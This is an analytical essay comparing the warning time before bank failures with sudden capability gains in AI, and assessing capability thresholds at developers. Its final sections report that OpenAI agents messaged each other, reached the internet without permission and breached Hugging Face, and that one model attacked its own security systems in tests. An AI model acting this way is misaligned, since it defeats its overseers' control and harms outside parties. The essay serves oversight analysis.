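The total for the week, about CHF 45 billion, was only a third of what Credit Suisse had lost in the last quarter of 2022. But after the first wave it had a smaller buffer and lower credit ratings, it could borrow little, and its trading partners were demanding more collateral. The Swiss National Bank lent it CHF 48 billion on Thursday and another CHF 20 billion on Friday. Without the second loan, Credit Suisse would have been insolvent by midday. On Sunday, March 19, it estimated that it needed around CHF 100 billion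 in cash to start the new week safely. UBS, its main domestic rival, agreed to take it over that evening, with government support.

FINMA offers several reasons why its measures did not restore confidence in Credit Suisse. The bank's directors were responsible for its strategy, and they announced one reorganization after another without completing any of them. FINMA could not fine the bank, had no regime for holding named senior managers responsible, and could not regularly publish its enforcement cases. FINMA (2024) adds that it lacked the power to intervene earlier. As the bank's supervisor, FINMA had an obvious interest in blaming the law. *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025) reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry also put the main blame on the bank's managers, but concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger.

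More power might not have been enough, because the measures did not address the reason customers were withdrawing money. Extra capital and liquidity made Credit Suisse better able to absorb losses, but its customers doubted that it would ever stop losing money. On March 15 FINMA and the central bank announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, which was true and had been throughout its decline. Customers withdrew more money the next day than on any other day that week.

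Swiss law also allowed the strongest step only late in a bank's decline. FINMA could order a restructuring only if it had good reason to fear that the bank's debts exceeded its assets or that the bank had serious liquidity problems, or if the bank missed its capital requirements after a deadline. A bank that met its requirements and still had cash could therefore refuse advice for months. When FINMA asked Credit Suisse to set up a data room where a buyer could inspect its records, the bank did so only after repeated intervention.

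The 169 days between the waves still gave the authorities enough time to prepare for Credit Suisse's failure, though not to prevent it. By March 19 they had four options in preparation: the sale to UBS, a restructuring that would have created about CHF 73 billion of capital, nationalization and bankruptcy. The restructuring orders were ready to sign, and foreign regulators had already seen the plan. But Switzerland had no law allowing the government to guarantee large central bank loans to a failing bank until it created one by emergency decree on March 16.

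### Heartland Tri-State and the ten wires

Heartland served Elkhart, a Kansas town of about 2,000 people. On March 31, 2023, it reported $139 million of assets and $13.7 million of capital, or almost 10 percent of assets. Examiners had rated it 2 overall and 1 for liquidity the previous August, and it had no open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024).

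Between May 30 and July 7, Heartland Tri-State's chief executive, Shan Hanes, initiated ten wire transfers totaling $47.1 million of the bank's money. He sent it to a cryptocurrency account in his own name, then to accounts that Federal Reserve staff believed scammers controlled. In this type of fraud, called "pig butchering", scammers gain a victim's trust, show him fake profits and persuade him to put in increasing sums. BankBeat reports that Hanes started with his own savings in December 2022, then used money embezzled from a church and an investment club. A court had sentenced him by August 2024, according to *Statement of Cory Nootnagel* (Nootnagel, 2024).

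Heartland borrowed to fund the wires, so its losses could exceed the cash it held. It owed nothing to other institutions in March. By late July it had drawn about $24 million from credit lines at another bank and about $21 million from a federal home loan bank.

Heartland had rules that should have stopped this. Six of the ten wires exceeded its daily limit, but employees approved them anyway. The inspector general's office thinks they were reluctant to challenge a man who had worked there for 30 years and was prominent in the town. On June 24 the board lowered the limit from $5 million to $3 million. The three wires sent after that totaled no more than about $19 million, judging from how far they exceeded the new limit. So at least $27 million, twice the bank's capital, had already gone when the board lowered the limit, and the bank was almost certainly insolvent by then.

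All ten wires were sent between two Call Report deadlines. The next report was due on July 30, and even that might not have shown the loss, because $36.2 million sat in a suspense account, which temporarily holds unexplained items. The supervisor found out on Friday, July 21, when Heartland's chief financial officer called. Examiners arrived on Tuesday, July 25, and calculated that the bank's tangible equity was −19.3 percent of assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City sent the PCA notice on Thursday, and the state closed Heartland the next day. The FDIC estimated the cost of the failure at $54 million.

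Heartland Tri-State is the closest of the three cases to a true jump, because the loss did not exist at the last report and nothing in the bank's condition pointed to it. The loss still happened in steps, which the people approving the wires could see, but the steps were very large. The average wire was worth 3.4 percent of the bank's assets. If each wire had been that size and had immediately counted as a loss, the leverage ratio would have fallen from 9.9 percent to 6.5, then to 3.1, then below zero. A supervisor checking daily would have seen a well capitalized bank after the first wire, an undercapitalized one after the second and an insolvent one after the third.

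The inspector general's office concluded that the Reserve Bank had no reason to expect such a failure. The office discusses a remedy that would apply before money leaves the bank, requiring more senior approval for larger transfers and board approval for the largest. The two lenders might also have noticed that a bank that previously had no debt had borrowed $45 million in a few weeks.

Other frauds have destroyed banks more slowly, with more opportunity for warning. Enloe State Bank in Texas failed in 2019 after losses on many irregular loans, a large share of them allegedly to fictitious borrowers. The failure cost the insurance fund $27.6 million, or 75 percent of the bank's assets, according to Reg Report's *Texas bank insider abuse, lax oversight by directors, led to first failure* (2019). Employees of Washington Federal Bank for Savings in Chicago, including its chief executive, also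 committed loan fraud. A government review found that quicker action by examiners might have exposed it sooner, according to American Banker's *OCC’s lax oversight compounded costs of thrift failure, IG says*. These two cases are closer to hidden decline because false loans stay on the books, where examiners can check on the borrowers.

The table compares the three failures of 2023, counting the takeover on March 19 as Credit Suisse's failure. Of the two US banks, only Heartland fell below the top PCA category, and it went straight to the bottom one.

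| | First Republic | Credit Suisse | Heartland Tri-State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Run, after a fall in asset values that reported capital left out | Two waves of withdrawals, after years of losses and scandals | Fraud, close to a jump |
| Supervisor's first clear warning | August 2022 | Red rating in 2020 | July 21, 2023 |
| Time from that warning to failure | About 8 months | More than 2 years | 7 days |
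| Time from the first large outflow to failure | 52 days | 169 days | 59 days |
| Lead time from a capital trigger | None; no trigger crossed | None; no trigger crossed | 1 day from the PCA notice |
| Rung at failure | Well capitalized | Met Swiss capital requirements | Critically undercapitalized |

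## Sudden capability gains in AI training

A ladder built on capability thresholds works only if dangerous abilities develop slowly enough for someone to notice them between tests. Since at least 2022, researchers have argued about whether these abilities develop that slowly.

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The training loss measures how far off its predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that the formulas describing this fall, called scaling laws, fit the data with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show whether a model has a particular ability, such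 as writing a working computer virus. Developers test for particular abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers.

### The early evidence for jumps

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that benchmark scores can jump while the loss falls smoothly. For example, versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives a score of 25 percent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent.

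*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a developer could test one model, find none of them, and cross several rungs with the next model.

The data had large gaps, however. GPT-3's two largest versions differ in size by a factor of 13, so the data don't show how a model with 50 billion parameters would have scored. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, notes that five data points spread over many orders of magnitude can make a smooth curve look discontinuous. It cites later work by Ruan and colleagues, whose method accurately predicted abilities previously considered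 emergent.

### Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation, which Shah and colleagues summarize. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, most of the apparent jumps came from multiple-choice accuracy or exact-match scoring, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the scoring gave partial credit, progress looked smoother and more predictable.

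Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. The share of fully correct answers is then the per-digit accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Digits right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

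The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that this rise looks like a sudden new ability when there are only a few measurements along the curve.

The same arithmetic is consistent with GPT-3's results. If the answers have four digits, whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 32, 53 and 95 percent, which is fast improvement but not a sudden jump from near zero.

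Some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, to test models saved partway through training. It scored them by the probability each model gave to the correct choice and by the Brier score, which measures the error in all the predicted probabilities. Both scores improved sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, as accuracy did.

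The test that Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence is also open to dispute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four successively larger models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The last step looks like a jump, but the series has an emergence score of only 8.5, below the test's threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that even by Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, about 8 percent of the BIG-Bench tasks with the sharpest breakthroughs remained emergent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps.

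### When the harm requires every step to succeed

A sudden gain can matter to an overseer even if it appears only under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose the ten digits are instead the ten steps of a cyberattack, and the attack fails if any step fails. A model that gets nine steps right does no damage, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Raising the accuracy of each step from 70 to 90 percent raises the chance of a successful attack from about 3 to 35 percent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends on what counts as mastering a task as well as on the formula for the score.

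Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about the all-or-nothing result in the end, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen a jump and know where to look. Both points weaken their own case for smooth progress.

A smooth measure still helps an overseer who has it in advance. If successive models complete 50, 60 and 70 percent of the steps, the trend is a clear warning while whole attacks still fail 97 times in 100. A developer could base its trigger on the share of steps completed. But someone has to list the steps beforehand and test each one, and Shah and colleagues note that many tasks, such as writing working code, have no straightforward partial score.

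The overseer can also run the whole task many more times. A model that is right on 50 percent of the steps completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts, so a hundred attempts would show no success nine times out of ten, but 10,000 would show about ten successes. A model that is right on 60 percent of the steps would succeed about sixty times in 10,000 attempts. The larger sample therefore shows a sixfold increase in successes, where a hundred attempts could show none for either model. Running this many attempts is practical when a computer can run and grade them, but much less so when each one takes hours or needs a human expert.

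### Different results from the same training

Researchers studying scaling usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds that differed only in random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data.

In the main experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers, which requires a method that works beyond the lengths in training. The researchers trained models of each size with 200 different random seeds. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will usually get something close to the most common result, and so will see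 a sudden jump even though the probability of success changed gradually.

The runs still fell into two clusters when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any one part of the answer.

Because training large language models from scratch many times would have cost too much, the researchers took two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their final layers to random values and resumed training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5 percent of the training data came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 percent MMLU data, some still scored near zero while others scored 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 scored at about chance level or better. The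 larger model reached that level consistently with 10 percent. Much of this jump consists of learning to answer with a letter, which is very different from acquiring a dangerous skill.

A third experiment is less open to that objection. Models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100 percent on sentences where the two rules give different results, but some learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

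These results show that forecasting from one trial run is risky. Suppose an ability appears in 10 percent of runs at a developer's trial size and in 60 percent at full size. A single trial would miss the ability nine times out of ten, though the full model would more likely than not have it. The developer would need 22 trial runs for a 90 percent chance of seeing the ability at least once.

In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared when the models were three layers deep, well before most runs of that kind succeeded. The best of several small runs may therefore give overseers an earlier warning than a typical one.

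It is unclear how often ordinary training splits in this way. Barez and colleagues cite a study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages regardless of the random seed, although a few runs differed substantially. Zhao and colleagues worked mostly with small models, on tasks where earlier researchers had seen sharp gains or split results. They found that the overall training loss did not split into clusters, so a developer who tracks only the loss wouldn't know which kind of run they had.

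### Grokking and internal warning signs

Jumps also occur within a single training run. In 2022 Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns to answer those too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed the inner workings of such a network. It was a one-layer version of the transformer, the basic design behind language models, and was trained only to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting restarts from zero after 112, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's accuracy on its training examples soon approached 100 percent while its accuracy on new ones remained low.

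The network finally learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and addition as rotation. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), it adds a and b by computing cos(ω(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, at a fixed set of frequencies ω. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer, because the rotation then ends where it started. Adding the cosines across these frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

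Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it the network already contained at earlier stages. They found that the network first memorized the examples, then gradually built up the circular method while its test accuracy barely changed. Finally, it lost the memorized answers, which had interfered with the general method, and test accuracy rose sharply. As with hidden decline at a bank, the change was gradual and the usual indicator did not show it.

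A measure like this for a dangerous ability would give an overseer advance warning, which test scores can't. But nobody has shown that such measures work on frontier models, the most capable ones. Barez and colleagues write that grokking experiments differ from the training of large language models in many ways, including the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it, and that no study has shown that the numerical results carry over. Another problem is that researchers usually work out what to measure by analyzing a finished network that already has the ability, then measure it in earlier versions. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behavior comes from looking back in this way.

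Some of that evidence comes from language models. In one experiment the survey describes, a model developed internal patterns that follow sentence structure before its scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. This suggests that lead time can exist outside grokking, but it does not show that anyone could have used that time.

Forecasts that don't require a finished model are closer to practical use. Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task of interest, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. They used the relationship between this shift and the amount of extra training data to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. A developer could use this method to forecast a known danger, but not one that nobody has thought to test for.

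### Jumps during reinforcement learning

Some of the sharpest recorded jumps in capability have come from reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train a model further after it has learned from text. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model puzzles based on an old computer game, in which it had to write programs that sort robots by the colored tapes they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions before. It solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only correct programs taught it nothing, because it never wrote one. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's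 success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps after the switch, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent.

At the study's default of 768 attempts per step, those 450 steps amount to about 350,000 attempts with almost no visible progress. A developer who tested the model at step 400 would have found a score close to zero and had little reason to expect a change. The score then jumped across almost the whole scale, so no safety margin based on it could have been large enough.

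Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines whether a training run produces a sudden gain in capability in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. Their models play a simple game of opening a locked chest, usually with a key. A good key fails a fifth of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. If 5 percent of locks have changed, two failures with the key raise the probability of a changed lock to 57 percent, and the player should switch to the hammer. The researchers designed the initial training so that models seldom saw anyone switch in time.

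The game had nine such rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of the 210 reinforcement learning runs that followed, 138 ended with the model having learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 with all nine, and only 19 in between. Two runs with the same settings could end differently, one with none and the other with all nine.

The odds were nevertheless predictable. The training method compares attempts in groups, and a group pushes the model toward switching only if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. If each attempt has a probability q of doing so, a group of N attempts contains a winner with probability

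1 − (1 − q)^N

The researchers could calculate the expected number of successful groups before a run began by adding up these probabilities over all the groups in the run. When that number was about 10, one run in ten showed a sudden capability gain. At 35, half of the runs did, and at 80, nine in ten did.

A run in these experiments usually made 102,400 attempts, in 25,600 groups of four. If one attempt in 3,000 switches and wins, about 34 groups would contain a success, which gives the ability roughly even odds of spreading through the whole model. Yet a tester who watched 100 attempts before training would have a 97 percent chance of seeing no successes.

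A run that shows no sudden gain is also weak evidence of safety. One version of the switch was so rare that no run learned it with the normal amount of training. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave runs four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 learned it, almost exactly the number they had predicted from their count.

If the same count worked for large models, a developer could estimate the risk of a jump by measuring how often a model succeeds by accident. Nobody has tested this yet. The models studied had at most 85 million parameters, and the figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. The researchers could calculate q because they knew exactly which action to look for, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar danger would not know this.

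### Whether general capability can jump

Google DeepMind's strategy depends on such jumps staying narrow. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not leap ahead if computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. A developer can then prepare for what the next few models might do and test its safeguards along the way. Shah and colleagues accept that some surprises will happen, but consider them manageable if a model doesn't go from incapable to reliable in one step, if surprises are rare, and if each affects only a narrow ability.

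Their case is partly historical. Grace and colleagues searched for sudden leaps in technologies that people were working hard to improve. They found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but concluded that one was fairly unlikely in AI. Shah and colleagues explain this by the division of labor. When thousands of researchers work on different parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part often has a limited effect because the other parts still hold back overall progress.

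Scores on broad benchmarks also improve fairly predictably. Owen extrapolated overall scores on collections such as MMLU across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model required.

Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence and found that most reported jumps on single tasks were no larger than 50 percentage points. Only a few went from guessing to above 90 percent, including GPT-3's on a set of math word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. In both cases, computing power had increased roughly tenfold or more since the previous model, an unusually large increase for a new model. Testing at smaller intervals might have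 shown a more gradual rise.

Barez and colleagues are more cautious. They write that testing a model at intermediate checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) offers "limited assurance" about the final model, because an ability can appear after a small increase in size or training time.

Both claims can be right, because one concerns general capability and the other concerns particular abilities. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills and a model acquires each of them suddenly, at a different time. The overall score still rises smoothly, one point at a time. Michaud and colleagues have proposed a theory of this kind to explain why training loss falls smoothly. Smooth overall progress is therefore poor evidence that a specific dangerous skill will develop gradually.

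Shah and colleagues reply in part that a single skill is rarely enough to cause severe harm, because a complex plan needs many skills and the missing ones limit what the model can do. This lowers the chance that any given jump matters, but it makes the last missing skill critical. Suppose a model performs nine steps of a ten-step attack with 99 percent reliability and the tenth with 5 percent. Its attacks succeed about 5 percent of the time. If its reliability on the tenth step jumps to 95 percent, they succeed 87 percent of the time. A developer could see that only one obstacle remained by testing each step, but would be surprised by the jump if they tested only whole attacks.

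The reinforcement learning results weaken the claim that a leap from failure to near-perfect performance almost never happens in one step. Sun and colleagues' model made such a leap within one training run, without getting larger. However, the researchers trained it on one family of puzzles and designed the training to make learning possible. In related tests, their models coped with harder variants and with combinations of familiar skills but did badly on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. These results fit the view that sudden gains are narrow in scope.

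Even if continuity holds, an overseer may not have enough time, because continuity limits progress per unit of computing power and research effort, not per month. At the rates Shah and colleagues cite, the computing power of the largest training runs quadruples every year, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result every eight months. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows about elevenfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes between eleven and twelve months. If AI systems took over much of the research and made progress ten times as fast, the same increase would take about five weeks. Shah and colleagues consider some acceleration plausible and expect that developers would then need AI systems to help with safety work as well.

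### Gains after training

A model can also become more capable after its developer has tested it. Users can give it tools, ask it to reason step by step, or run it inside a program that checks its work. Many studies of emergence keep such aids fixed to isolate the effect of scale, so they may understate the jumps that occur in practice, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

Checking and retrying can greatly raise the success rate on tasks with many steps. In the ten-step attack described earlier, the model completed each step 70 percent of the time and the whole attack 3 percent of the time. If a program can detect a failed step and let the model try it up to three times, those rates rise to 97 percent and 76 percent with no change to the model. This assumes that failures are detectable, harmless and independent, which would often be untrue of a real attack, where a failed step might alert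 the victim.

Some aids work only on models above a certain scale. In early studies, step-by-step reasoning was one of them, so a developer who tried it only on a small model could have wrongly concluded that it made no difference at any scale.

A short period of further training can have similarly uneven effects. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, and tested the resulting models on artificial school math problems. Early checkpoints improved little. Later ones improved when the training rewarded correct answers. In a late training phase called mid-training, checkpoints abruptly began to make large gains even when the rewards were random. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so these gains presumably came from abilities the model already had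 but did not show in ordinary tests.

Shah and colleagues worry most that someone outside the developer will discover a technique that improves a model already in public use. Many users could then at once gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. A developer that tests only when it trains a new model would not test again at that point, so its thresholds have to leave room for improvements that nobody has found yet.

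## Safety levels and incidents at AI developers in 2026

OpenAI raised its rating of its models' cyber abilities twice in 2026, first to High and then to Critical. Both are capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it first published in December 2023. In July, between the two ratings, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates of these events help show whether OpenAI had enough time on each rung and how long it took to notice that something had gone wrong.

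### From High to Critical in seven months

Both levels concern cyberattacks, especially those that use zero-days, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model can work without a person guiding each step. It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

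OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. It had decided earlier to plan as though each new model could reach that level, so safeguards could apply before there was proof that a model had reached it. The safeguards were mainly aimed at misuse by customers. OpenAI trained its models to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers (programs that detect harmful use), and looked for abuse afterwards.

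For a Critical model, OpenAI also has to guard against unauthorized actions by the model itself. Those safeguards have to work inside the company from the moment training produces the ability, so they must be ready before then, whereas a developer can finish its protections against misuse by customers between training and release.

OpenAI was in that position in August, with an unreleased model called Astra.

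| Date, 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August 6 | After a few days of tests, OpenAI concludes that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra |
| August 7 | It announces this and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security controls |
| August 18 | A significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs are still on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
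| September 1 | It declares Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It begins to release Astra |

OpenAI acted quickly on the test results, publishing *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it reached its conclusion. By comparison, a US bank has 30 days to file its quarterly report. But Astra may have had the ability for some time before OpenAI learned of it through the tests.

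OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the stronger security requirements for research to the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. These requirements include better isolation for code that models write and tighter control of internet access. On August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was still moving its research onto the new systems. It had spent about six months at the High level without completing a development environment fit for a Critical model.

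OpenAI dealt with the delay by pausing the work. The speed of decline in the timing condition is usually outside the overseer's control. A bank supervisor, for example, can't tell depositors to wait while it drafts an order. But an AI developer can stop the decline by stopping training, because a model that nobody trains or uses doesn't become more dangerous. This makes a late response much less harmful, provided the developer stops in time. Pausing doesn't affect other developers' models, and OpenAI expects many of those, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

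OpenAI also reported that waiting came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to run.

### Whether Astra's safeguards were ready for release

OpenAI tightened its controls on August 6 because it was unsure how capable Astra was. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Confirmation took another 26 days, and waiting for it would have delayed the tighter controls by that long.

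OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient. On September 1, the company declined to say exactly when it would release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release began two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

On a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. This result is less reassuring than it looks because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the calculation leaves out the classifiers, which should catch some of the answers that the model gives.

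OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the security systems around them when they couldn't solve a task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may still make rare attempts, especially if the number of tests was small. For example, a model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3 percent, and a large training run gives a model far more than 100 opportunities.

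### Cyber ability against the broader trend

The faster the relevant ability grows, the less time a developer has on a rung. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures cyber ability in time horizons. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its test suite, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

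In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

Suppose each rung of a ladder is set at ten times the task length of the one before. Reaching the next rung then takes about 3.3 doublings.

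| Estimate | Doubling time | Time between rungs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 27 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 14 months |

A developer who relied on the November estimate would have lost 11 months of expected lead time in three months, even without counting the two new models. It's too early to tell whether those models mark a new trend or a single break from the old one.

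The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on the amount of text a model could process. The results don't show how much harder a task would have to be before the models failed, so the tests no longer measure the models' limits when an overseer most needs them to.

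METR, a research nonprofit, measures a broader range of software tasks. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, so the model fits the general software trend fairly well even though it broke the cybersecurity trend. A developer that set its rungs by general software ability would have had little reason to expect a surprise in cybersecurity. The difference may be partly an artifact, since both estimates rest on small numbers of models and long tasks.

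### How small gains complete a whole attack

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the model must carry out an entire attack. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

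AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and, as in the ten-step attack described earlier, a model has to get through all of them.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
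|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

On this simplified view, Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5 because it was about two percentage points more reliable at each step. That difference would barely change an index that averages many tests, but it would show up in a rung based on completed attacks.

The model improved on "Cooling Tower" without a change of name, so a developer or regulator that tests once per released model could have missed the improvement. But ten attempts are few, and an earlier checkpoint may have been closer to success than it looked. A model that completes a range 10 percent of the time would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

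OpenAI has since proposed an even broader measure, perplexity, for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Perplexity is a version of the training loss that leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its own figures for successive models, and the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Perplexity then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onward.

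An overseer tracking perplexity would therefore have seen almost nothing during years when OpenAI's models became much more capable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The figures may also be inaccurate, because OpenAI had little text that it could be sure the models had not seen. A shared measure could still help limit the overall pace of development, but a rung for cyberattacks needs a test of how well a model can carry them out.

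### How long OpenAI took to notice the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran to measure its models' capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents | −60 |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission | −46 |
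| Late May | An internal team notices both kinds of behavior | about −45 |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | −6 |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access | −3 |
| July 11 | Agents breach Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | +5 |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | +8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | +9 |
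| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | +10 |

As at Silicon Valley Bank, a slow process and a fast one were running at once. The agents took three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI didn't receive an alert until eight days after that, when Hugging Face had already told the public about the intrusion. Judged on the fast process alone, OpenAI failed the timing condition badly.

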